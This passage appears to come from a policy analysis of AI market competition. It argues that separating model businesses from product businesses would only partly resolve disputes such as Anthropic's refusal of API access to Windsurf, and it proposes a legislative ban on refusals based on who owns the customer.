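Separation would also have only partly resolved the two best-known disputes. It would have removed Anthropic's incentive to protect Claude Code from Windsurf, but both refusals were mainly about who was buying the customer. A model business with no products of its own would still have a reason to refuse a customer owned by a competing model developer. To stop that, a legislature would need to ban refusals based on who owns the customer, with safeguarded API access as the remedy.
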